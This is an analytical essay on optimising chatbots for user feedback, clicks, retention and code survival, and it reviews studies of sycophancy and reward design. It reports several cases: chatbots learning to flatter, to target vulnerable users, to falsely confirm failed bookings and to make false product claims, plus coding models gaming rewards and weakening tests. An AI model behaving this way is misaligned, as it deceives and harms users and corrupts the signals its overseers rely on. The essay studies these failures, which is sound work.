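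In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 versions of models from five families. They found that models trained only to predict text rarely gave up an answer when a user objected, but every later version did. In Yang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the text-prediction models gave up correct answers more often than later versions did. Text-prediction models aren't built for conversation, so the results may differ because of how each team prompted them. But both teams found sycophancy in models that had not yet been through preference training.

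These findings don't rule out thumbs ratings as a cause of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues' models were small, and their preference stage used fixed sets of compared answers instead of reinforcement learning on users' reactions. But a developer who dropped thumbs ratings would probably still have a somewhat sycophantic chatbot.

### Singling out susceptible users

OpenAI's update made the model flatter people so widely that the problem was obvious within two days. The problem would have been harder to spot if the model had flattered only the people who rewarded it.

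Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on thumbs ratings can produce this behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with ordinary safety training, and had language models play its users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot towards answers that earned a thumbs-up and away from those that earned a thumbs-down, then ran another round with the new version.

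In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist to people who wanted to go back to drugs or violence, and it learned to encourage them. In another, the tool it used to book trips failed without the user seeing, and it learned to say that the booking had gone through. It also learned to leave out the bad consequences when users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and to agree with political opinions, however extreme. Most of this behaviour was rare at the start and appeared within a few rounds.

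At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is especially unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made most therapy users prefer sound advice and only a minority reward encouragement. Even when only 2% of therapy users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate answers.

The arithmetic explains why such a small group is enough. Suppose encouragement raises approval by 30 percentage points among susceptible users and lowers it by 30 among everyone else. If 2% of users are susceptible, encouraging everybody changes overall approval by

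$$0.02 \times 30 - 0.98 \times 30 = -28.8 \text{ points}$$

Encouraging only the susceptible users raises it by 0.6 points. This gain shrinks as the susceptible minority gets smaller, but it never becomes negative, so training favours telling users apart as long as something in the conversation identifies the susceptible ones. In the main experiment, the background notes on susceptible users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The chatbot still learned to target them when the notes left this out.

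When 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the resulting chatbot still scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. The benchmarks presumably lacked the cues that triggered its harmful answers.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, but it improved the benchmark scores, so it could have falsely reassured a developer.

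The other remedy was to have GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A filter for lies wouldn't catch this, and users might not notice it either.

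The users in the experiment were all simulated, and they rewarded harmful answers because the researchers had set them up to, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do the same. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument requires only that a few such people exist, and that running the experiment on vulnerable users would raise ethical problems. They also cite a study in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct.

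This is a good answer to the question of how common such users are, but real feedback is also much scarcer than simulated feedback. If 2% of the 100,000 hearted messages behind Meta's reward model came from susceptible users, that would be 2,000 examples, and nobody has shown whether so few would be enough. Meta's live tests found more cheerful answers and unnecessary goodbyes but no manipulation, though harm to 2% of users could easily be missed in averages over all of them.

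### Facebook ads written for clicks

Meta has also trained a model on the original audience signal, the click. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, which Meta trained with click-through rate as the reward. The model was made for Meta's Text Generation tool, which suggests other versions of an advertiser's text.

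Advertisers on Facebook often run several texts with the same picture and the same audience. The researchers paired such texts, labelled the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred, and trained a reward model on the pairs, as in standard RLHF. The clicks of thousands of people who saw the ads thus replaced the judgement of one paid rater. They also penalised length, because the language model otherwise tended to write overly long text.

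From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model that imitated good ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate of about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for those with the earlier model, a relative increase of 6.7%. The paper's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for that increase of about 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which suggests that they liked its writing.

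The paper reports no results for conversions. In a footnote, the researchers acknowledge that click-through rate is a proxy for the true goal, the conversion rate, and say they used clicks because conversions were too sparse. Meta had been aiming ads at likely buyers for years, but it went back to clicks to train a model to write the ads.

Jiang and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. An increase in clicks alone doesn't show that. If 6.7% more people click, but each click is 6.3% less likely to lead to a sale, total sales stay the same. An advertiser who pays by the click would then pay 6.7% more for the same sales.

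More clicks might still have meant more sales. The texts in each pair shared the same picture and audience, so the reward model couldn't just learn which products attract habitual clickers. Advertisers also had to approve each text, which gives some protection against clickbait and false claims. But an advertiser who judges texts by their click-through rates has no reason to reject one that gets clicks by overpromising.

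### Simulated sales, votes and engagement

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether models become more deceptive when they learn from an audience's choices. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling electronics listed on Amazon, campaigning for real political candidates, and writing social media posts about news articles.

For each product, the model wrote two sales pitches. Twenty customers simulated by GPT-4o mini each chose one, and the researchers trained the model on the more popular pitch. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They simulated voters and social media users in the same way. The researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful, and they then used GPT-4o to check new texts for false claims and other faults.

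According to the paper's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure means that the trained model's pitches won about 56% of contests against the untrained model's, instead of 50%. The deception figure is a relative change, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more in every thousand. The two figures come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%.

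Even the figure of three in a thousand is uncertain, because two of GPT-4o's three checks of the pitches found the same rate of misrepresentation before and after training.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, describing each person by age, income and similar details instead of a short biography. The table shows all eight sales runs.

| Audience | Model and training | Contests won | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
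|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen, choices | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Biographies | Qwen, choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Biographies | Llama, choices | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Biographies | Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Demographics | Qwen, choices | 54.0% | 1.17% | 1.27% |
| Demographics | Qwen, choices and comments | 57.8% | 1.17% | 1.23% |
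| Demographics | Llama, choices | 58.8% | 2.44% | 2.70% |
| Demographics | Llama, choices and comments | 57.1% | 2.44% | 3.58% |

Misrepresentation rose in every run, which is some evidence of a real effect, but most of the increases are small. The untrained Qwen model scored 0.91% in one set of tests and 1.17% in the other, a difference that training can't explain. With the first audience, Qwen became more deceptive but its sales barely rose, so its false claims weren't helping it sell. The last row is the clearest case of misrepresentation and sales rising together.

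The other tasks gave less consistent results. Among social media posts by Qwen, the share containing false information rose from 1.66% to 4.79% in the run with the largest engagement gain. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. For Llama, the share fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same training, although its posts also became more popular. False claims in campaign statements rose by about 25% with the first audience and didn't change on average with the second. Populist language rose with both audiences, but whether that is a fault is more a matter of political opinion than whether a death toll is correct.

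El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama model and one by the untrained model, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description 520 times out of 925 (56.2%), close to the simulated result. Since no one had to spend any money, a "sale" in this experiment is a stated preference between two texts, which is more like a thumbs-up than a purchase.

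Real purchases would be a better test, but they wouldn't remove the problem. If the shop's page contradicts an ad's false promise, the person can leave without buying. Optimising for purchases therefore discourages false promises that people see through before they pay, but not those they can check only afterwards. In one example from the paper, a trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The customer would find out what the case was made of when it arrived.

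The simulated customers never received a product, so they couldn't return it or leave a bad review if a claim was false. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might do so. Suppose an honest pitch for the case sells 50 and customers send back two, while a false one sells 56 and they send back 12. A system rewarded for sales will learn to write the false pitch, but rewarding it for the cases customers keep will teach it to write the honest one, which leads by 48 to 44. If most buyers can't tell silicone from cheaper rubber, though, few will return the case, and the false pitch will earn more reward under either measure.

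## Training on later outcomes instead of immediate reactions

A shop can judge its sales pitches by how many watch cases its customers keep, rather than how many they buy. The developer of an AI assistant could also use a later outcome, but would first have to decide what counts as a conversion. The table lists five candidates.

| Later outcome | What the developer records | Usual delay | How a model could game it | What it misses |
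|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code still in place | Lines or characters the user keeps | Minutes to months | Padding, or making only safe edits | Bugs nobody has found |
| Task completed | Tests that pass, or a booking that exists | Seconds to hours | Shortcuts that satisfy the check | Whether it was the right task |
| Purchase without regret | Items kept, or ratings after use | Days to weeks | Recommending things with hidden faults | Good purchases the user never made |
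| Later survey | Answers to a question asked afterwards | Days to months | Leaving people pleased but misinformed | People who don't answer |
| Return visit | Whether the user opens the app again | A day to a month or more | Encouraging a habit | People who got what they needed and left |

Pleasing users can sometimes improve later signals as easily as immediate ones. A user who enjoys flattery may come back the next day and answer a survey favourably a month later.

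### Rating advice after seeing the result

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people rate a shopping assistant's advice after learning how their purchase turned out. In each simulated conversation, a customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot had a table of the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. A large language model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations. The researchers then trained small Llama models on 10,000 of these comparisons.

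With immediate feedback, which is how RLHF usually works, the simulated customer gave a verdict straight after deciding what to buy. With "partial hindsight", the customer first learned part of the outcome, such as whether the television had 8K resolution, and with "oracle hindsight", all of it.

The researchers also scored how well each customer had done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who spent $500 when a suitable television cost $400 scored 0.8. Under immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose during training while their average score fell below zero, worse than if they had all bought nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. With partial hindsight, satisfaction and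 the score rose together.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one of the two chatbots, with the results below.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return | 64% | 23% |

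With about 100 people in each group, chance could easily produce the difference in the first row. An A/B test of satisfaction at the end of the conversation would therefore have given the developer no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. People who gave the chatbot trained with hindsight higher immediate ratings also tended to do better, but there was no significant link for the other chatbot. Immediate ratings seem to stop being a good proxy for later outcomes once someone optimises for them.

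Simulating the outcomes avoids having to wait for real ones, or to let people come to harm. Let $z$ be what the user believes and intends after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world, and $U$ how well things turn out. An immediate rating roughly reflects

$$E_{s \sim b(z)}\left[U(s,z)\right]$$

where $b(z)$ is the user's own picture of the world, which the chatbot can distort. A rating with simulated hindsight reflects

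$$E_{s \sim P}\left[U(s,z)\right]$$

where $P$ is a simulator that never sees the conversation. The chatbot can still raise this second quantity by changing what the user does, but not by making the user too hopeful. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot wrote.

Training could still exploit the simulator's errors. If the simulator overestimated how often landlords fix a boiler after a legal threat, the chatbot would learn to recommend legal threats, even without exaggerating anything to the user. The shopping experiment largely avoided this problem because a table held the right answers. Most advice has no such table, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages. People in the human study also shopped for requirements the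 researchers had given them, and those who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they would not have known to criticise a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase.

### Code that stays in place

Coding assistants have the closest thing to a real conversion, because the code they write stays in the program, where the software can check on it later. GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub originally optimised it for acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers accept, but found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*.

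Suppose Copilot can either finish a word, adding six characters, or write a 200-character function. Programmers accept the word 60% of the time and keep it. They accept the function 30% of the time and keep 70% of its characters. The word has twice the acceptance rate, but it adds an average of 3.6 lasting characters per suggestion, compared with 42 for the function.

GitHub now also optimises for accepted and retained characters. A newer model raised these by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Its suggestions also appeared with 35% less delay, which probably made programmers more willing to use them, so the gains may not come entirely from better code. GitHub doesn't say how long a character must stay in the code to count as retained.

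Counting characters favours longer suggestions. An early version of the model, trained with reinforcement learning, produced overlong suggestions with too many comments, which are notes in a program that don't affect what it does. GitHub called this reward hacking and began penalising unnecessary comments. It didn't say which part of the reward caused the problem, but measuring retained characters wouldn't have prevented it, since programmers have little reason to delete harmless comments.

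Cursor's editor has a similar feature called Tab, which learns from whether users accept its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

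so the model does best by staying silent whenever $p$ is below 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before, with far fewer unwanted ones. Acceptance is an immediate reaction, like a click, and this result suggests that a reaction can be a useful reward if the model also pays for bothering people.

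Composer, Cursor's model for larger changes, shows the opposite weakness from Copilot's comments. It learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands and asking needless questions instead of writing code. Rewarding a model for the total amount of code that stays encourages it to write more, while rewarding the share that stays encourages it to write only code that is likely to stay. Cursor reported this share as a test result but did not publish Composer's full reward.

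Most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour. As the model takes on longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

People can disagree about whether a line of code is "still in place" after several months. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines that AI agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects. They varied nine choices about how to measure survival, such as whether renaming a variable counts as a change and how to follow a line that moves. Across these variations, code from agents that a programmer supervises, mostly Copilot, almost never appeared shorter-lived than human code.

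Whether code by Devin, an agent that works on its own, changed sooner than human code depended on the method. When the researchers compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that it did. Once they allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together, only three did, no more than chance would produce. A developer that trained a model on how long code survives would have to pick one definition of survival, and the model could then exploit whatever that definition left out.

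Measuring how long code survives also misses faults. In a study by Xia and Miller that Rahman and colleagues describe, agents' code lasted about as long as human code but had a 49% higher rate of corrective changes. Another study, cited in *Will It Survive?* (2026), found that agents' contributions more often needed a follow-up fix within 30 days. But people often change code for reasons that don't reflect badly on it. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which the most common reason for changing AI-written files was to extend their features.

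### Asking again a month later

Most conversations produce no code to inspect, but a developer can ask people later what they think. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, show why the timing matters. They made five versions of a Llama model, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly, by adjusting its internal activations. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and took a personal interest in the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of the five versions for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

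After the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, partly because people had come to find the colder versions more engaging. A developer that relied on first impressions would have overestimated how much people wanted a friendly chatbot.

But what the researchers asked mattered as well as when they asked it. On average, people didn't find the friendlier versions more helpful over the month, and the comparison between versions stayed stable. So on the first day, asking about helpfulness could have been a better guide to the following month than asking about engagement.

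Many people also don't answer later surveys. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and only 439 of them answered again about a year later. A developer that trained on these later answers would have none from the other 63%, some of whom may have stopped using the app because they disliked it.

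### Return visits as a reward

A company can record return visits without asking users anything, and it has a commercial reason to want them. In 2023 the chatbot company Chai Research treated retention as its main goal, but didn't train on it directly. Retention was the share of new users who were active on the 30th day after their first conversation, so each test was slow and expensive. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, therefore looked for quicker signals they could train on to increase retention.

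They trained reward models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation, whether the user would accept a reply without pressing "retry" to get a different one, or both. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message and sent the one the reward model scored highest. At least 10,000 new users tried each version for 30 days. The table shows changes compared with a chatbot that had no reward model.

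| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In the 30-day test, the version that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Chai would therefore have picked the wrong short-term signal if it had looked only at conversation length, which it usually measured over 12 hours. Pressing "retry" is a clearer signal than sending another message, because it is plainly a complaint.

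*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar split among users of Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot. The people with the longest conversations came back less often than those with shorter ones. These figures are only correlations, whereas Chai's come from a randomised experiment.

Chai's experiment doesn't show that the people who came back were better off. Some users may return because the chatbot is useful or fun, and others because they have come to depend on it. Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it, which usually go together but can separate, as in addiction. Kirk and colleagues found signs of this. The appeal of the friendlier versions faded, but people who used them reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship, both by about 6 points out of 100.

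The friendlier versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after four weeks. Across all versions, 23% of people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one. The friendliest version put some people off, and attachment peaked at a moderate level of friendliness. A company that tuned its chatbot for return visits might therefore settle on a version that doesn't seem excessive to anyone.

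The trial asked everyone to chat every weekday, so it couldn't measure who would have come back by choice. Zhang and colleagues were able to measure this because they followed people who chose to use Character.AI. People who used it more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it a year later. Those who kept up heavy use had slightly lower well-being, and the difference was mostly linked to spending less time with other people in person. The direction of cause is uncertain, since people who see less of their friends may turn to a chatbot for company.

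In another four-week study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), participants became more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and socialised less, but felt less lonely. Everyone used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain the changes in loneliness and socialising.

The evidence that chatbots harm the average user is therefore weak, but the case against using retention as a reward requires only that dependence brings some people back. Training on return visits would then reward a model for making people dependent, just as OpenAI's flattering version of ChatGPT did well on daily returns. It would not reward the model for writing a letter that got a landlord to fix the boiler, because the tenant would have no need to ask again.

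### Why the advertising remedy is hard to copy

A shop wants sales, and can tell the ad platform when one happens. A general assistant has no single outcome equivalent to a sale, because it may help the same person with a tax form, a poem and a quarrel with a sister. The tax office will accept or reject the form, but there is no similar test for the poem, and two people could reasonably disagree about whether a reconciliation with the sister was a good outcome. A developer would need a different conversion for each kind of request, and would have to guess which one applied.

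Late outcomes also cause more trouble in training than in ad bidding. A click from last month remains a usable example for a model that predicts sales, even if prices have changed since. But policy gradient, the method Cursor uses for Tab, strictly needs examples from the version of the model it is about to adjust. If Cursor releases a new version of Composer every five hours and waits 30 days for an outcome, 144 newer versions will have come out by the time the outcome arrives. Developers can reuse older examples, but Jackson and colleagues say this makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

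When a user comes back after a month, the developer also has to decide which of perhaps hundreds of replies to reward. Chai faced a small version of this problem when it labelled replies by whether the conversation continued. If a user left, the company could count only the last reply as a failure, or the last two, four or eight. Counting two worked better than counting one, and counting more didn't help. Any such rule assumes that the fault lies near the end, much as last-click attribution assumes that the last ad clicked caused the sale. But a user may leave because of a mistake twenty messages earlier, or because their problem is solved.

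A rough calculation shows how faint the signal from a single reply can be. Suppose 30% of users return after a month, and a better style of reply raises that by 2 percentage points when the chatbot uses it 20 times, or 0.1 points for each reply. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with a 30% rate is about 0.46. By the formula that Lewis and Rao used for ad trials, reliably detecting a difference $\delta$ takes

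$$n = 2\left(\frac{3 \times 0.46}{\delta}\right)^2$$

users in each group. For all 20 replies together, $\delta$ is 0.02 and $n$ is about 9,500, roughly the size of Chai's groups. For one reply, $\delta$ is 0.001 and $n$ is about 3.8 million. A reward model can pool similar replies to reduce the noise, but it still needs vastly more data than a comparison of two whole versions. Retention and other distant outcomes are therefore much better suited to deciding which version to release than to training individual replies.

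Finding out what happened to users afterwards can also be intrusive. Ad tracking already raises privacy concerns when it records that a man bought boots. To learn whether its assistant's advice worked, a developer might need to know whether a rash turned out to be serious or whether someone left their husband. People already tell chatbots a lot. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100, well above the other signs of attachment. But they may not want the company to check up on them later.

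### Short-term signals checked against later ones

One partial remedy is to keep using quick signals, but choose and weight them by how well they predict the outcome that matters. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a general method. Let $Y$ be the long-term outcome, $S$ a set of short-term signals and $X$ what was known about the person beforehand. From older data that include all three, a researcher estimates

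$$\mu(s,x) = E\left[Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\right]$$

which is the expected outcome for someone with those signals and that background. This prediction is the surrogate index. In a new A/B test, the researcher calculates it for everyone and compares the averages of the two groups, without waiting for the real outcome.

Suppose an assistant's developer wants to know how useful people will say it has been three months from now, on a 100-point scale. In past data, people who finished their task gave ratings 12 points higher, and people who asked for a rewrite gave ratings 8 points lower. If a new version raises the share who finish by 5 percentage points and lowers the share who ask for a rewrite by 2, the index predicts a gain of

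$$0.05 \times 12 + 0.02 \times 8 = 0.76 \text{ points}$$

The method makes three assumptions. First, the groups differ only by chance and in known background characteristics, which randomisation ensures. Second, the new version affects the outcome only through the short-term signals, an assumption called surrogacy. Third, the signals predict the outcome in the test the same way they did in the older data. If the new version persuades people that they have finished their tax form when they haven't, the second and third assumptions fail, and the predicted gain could be entirely wrong.

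Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They estimated how early employment, earnings and benefits predicted later employment in three places, then applied those relationships to a fourth. Six quarters of data gave estimates close to the programme's measured effects over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. They propose building a library of signals that have passed such tests, so that later studies of similar programmes can reuse them.

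Some evidence suggests that a surrogate can also guide decisions, not just measure their effects. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared policies for choosing which customers to target. A policy trained on a surrogate index for 18-month revenue did detectably better than existing practice, but one trained on the first one to six months of revenue did not. Those policies could only choose among customers, whereas a language model can change what it writes, which gives it many more ways to raise a signal without improving the outcome.

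*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days in 200 A/B tests at Netflix. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But the predictions identified only 65–79% of the tests with a significant gain after 63 days. Overall agreement can look high if most tests find no significant effect at either point.

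People who run such experiments generally don't worry much about short tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. Participants largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. The exceptions are mostly in a few areas, including content quality, as with Facebook's measures against clickbait. The paper also cites an experiment in which the search engine Bing deliberately gave worse results. Users at first made more effort to refine their searches, then gradually came back less often.

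That example is worrying for anyone who judges a chatbot by how many messages it receives, because a worse answer can also bring more follow-up questions. Sigerson and colleagues note that chatbots may have a similar problem to ranking systems, but almost all their evidence comes from older kinds of platform.

A surrogate can also stop working once people act on it. One participant at the workshop described a team that finds activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60, and then sends everyone a notification every 7 days. More people would be active on the seventh day, but because of the notification, not for the reasons that made early activity predictive. A surrogate can mislead even before anyone acts on it. People with plenty of free time tend to be active both now and later, which makes early activity look more important than it is. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox,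 a change raises the short-term signal but lowers the long-term outcome, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains.

### Holdouts and automatic checks

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. For a chatbot, this could mean keeping a random group of users on an older version for several months, then comparing their retention, well-being and answers to a later survey with those of users on the new version. This avoids the credit problem because it compares whole versions. It also helps with privacy because the developer needs only averages, which it could get by asking volunteers in each group what happened to them.

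Few companies have run enough long experiments to learn a surrogate from them alone, since that takes at least as many experiments as the surrogate has signals. But even a handful can show whether an existing surrogate is reliable. A holdout keeps some people on a version that may be worse, however, and its results are hard to interpret if the developer keeps changing the new version during the experiment. After six months, the developer might know that the changes had helped overall but not which ones had helped.

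Automatic checks give a much faster answer where they exist. Before releasing a Copilot model, GitHub inserts the model's suggestions into real projects, builds the programs and runs their tests. This catches errors such as a misspelled variable name, whether or not a programmer would have noticed them. GitHub found that test results weren't enough to tell whether programmers would like the code, so it also has another language model score the suggestions, asks its own developers to try them and runs A/B tests.

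A check also covers only what someone thought to test. A coding model that can edit the tests might make them pass by weakening them. In the simulated booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, comparing the chatbot's claims with the booking system's records would have exposed its false confirmations. The same check would have missed the cases where the chatbot talked people out of their trips, because the chatbot neither made a booking nor claimed to have made one.

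## Who bears the cost when the signal is wrong

Long experiments and independent checks cost money, and a developer is more likely to pay for them if it also loses something when a signal is misleading. An advertising platform could lose money through its customers. The boot shop lost money when it paid 50 cents each for clicks from people who bought nothing. It could compare its advertising bill with its sales and, if the comparison looked bad, spend next month's budget somewhere else. The platform therefore had a reason to look for buyers if it wanted to keep the shop's budget.

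### Three conditions for correction

This pressure works only if the customer bears the loss, can observe the outcome and can leave. eBay bore the loss and could have stopped buying ads on searches for its own name at any time, but it couldn't see that they were wasted until it ran an experiment.

The table applies the conditions to advertisers and to people who use feeds and chatbots.

| | Bears the loss? | Observes the outcome? | Able to leave? |
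|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | Yes, in money | Counts sales, but rarely knows which ones the ad caused | Yes |
| Feed user | In time and mood | Partly, often afterwards | Yes, but friends stay behind |
| Chatbot subscriber | The fee and the results of bad advice | Well for code, badly for most advice | Yes, but may lose saved history |
| Free chatbot user | The results of bad advice | Same as a subscriber | Yes, but the developer loses little revenue |
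| Business customer | Yes, if its own staff use the chatbot | Often, by testing | Yes, after some engineering work |

An advertiser can compare its spending with its sales because both are in dollars. Someone who spends an evening reading angry posts loses that time, but nobody puts a dollar figure on the loss for them.

A chatbot subscriber who pays a flat $20 a month and asks 200 questions pays 10 cents per answer, whether the answer is good or bad. The larger loss comes from acting on a bad answer, and the developer doesn't share it. If a chatbot writes a tenant too timid a letter about a broken boiler, the tenant may go without heating for another month, and will probably blame the landlord. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, people rated the misleading chatbot about as highly as the honest one until they learned what they had bought.

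Some users notice when a chatbot flatters them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 in a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users described trying the same prompt on Claude or Gemini, pretending to be someone else, or deliberately proposing a weak business idea and watching ChatGPT approve it. These tests work best on subjects the user already understands, but people often ask about unfamiliar ones.

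Comparing versions from memory is even less reliable. One user remembered the April 2025 version of GPT-4o as objective and only the later ones as too agreeable, although OpenAI had to withdraw an update that month because it was too flattering. Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so they can show how some people detect sycophancy, but not how many miss it.

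Free users have the same difficulty, and the developer loses less when they leave. According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI shows no ads to people on its Plus, Pro and Business plans or to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, so most people who see the ads presumably pay little or nothing. At $25 per 1,000 impressions, someone who sees 100 ads a month brings in $2.50. OpenAI would notice if millions of these users left, but losing one matters much less than losing a subscriber or an advertiser. An advertiser whose ad appears below an answer can also get a report of its clicks, spending and conversions, while the person who asked the question gets no report on whether the answer worked.

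A business that buys a model for its own programmers comes closest to the advertiser's position. It loses money on poor work, can try two models on the same tasks, and can change supplier. But a business can also put the model into an app for other people. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, gave such businesses broad freedom to instruct the model. OpenAI trusted that businesses that restricted their users too much would be "less competitive in an open market".

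That argument relies on users leaving. Yet OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that users may not know what instructions a business has given the model, and that their goals may differ from the business's. The owner of a companion app that earns money from long chats could test several models and buy the one people find hardest to stop talking to. That owner would meet all three conditions, and the resulting pressure on the model's developer would work against the app's users.

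### How use can rise while welfare falls

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how people who keep coming back to a platform could be losing a lot, even if it is run only to make them happy. The paper compares this to a party where a guest absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. A kind host sees the empty bowl and refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would put it somewhere else.

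Their model splits a user into two decision-makers, system 1 and system 2. System 1 is impulsive and continues to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it. System 2 thinks ahead, and the researchers treat its preferences as what the user really wants. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth $\bar v$ to it on average. For every item, the user also gives up $W$, the value of whatever else they could have done with the time. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability $q$. Each item triggers system 1 with probability $p$, which the researchers call the content's moreishness.

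A visit then has two parts. The user first looks at an average of $1/(1-q)$ items that system 2 wants, gaining $\bar v - W$ from each. After that, system 2 would like to stop, but the user carries on until an item fails to trigger system 1. This adds $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which costs $W$ and brings no benefit. The expected net value of a visit, $S$, and its expected length, $T$, are

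$$E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the net value would be negative, system 2 decides not to visit at all.

As an invented example, let $\bar v$ be 1.5, $W$ be 1 and $q$ be 0.9. The user wants ten items per visit and gains half a unit from each. The table shows what happens if the platform chooses increasingly moreish content and nothing else changes.

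| Moreishness, $p$ | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | No visits | 0 |

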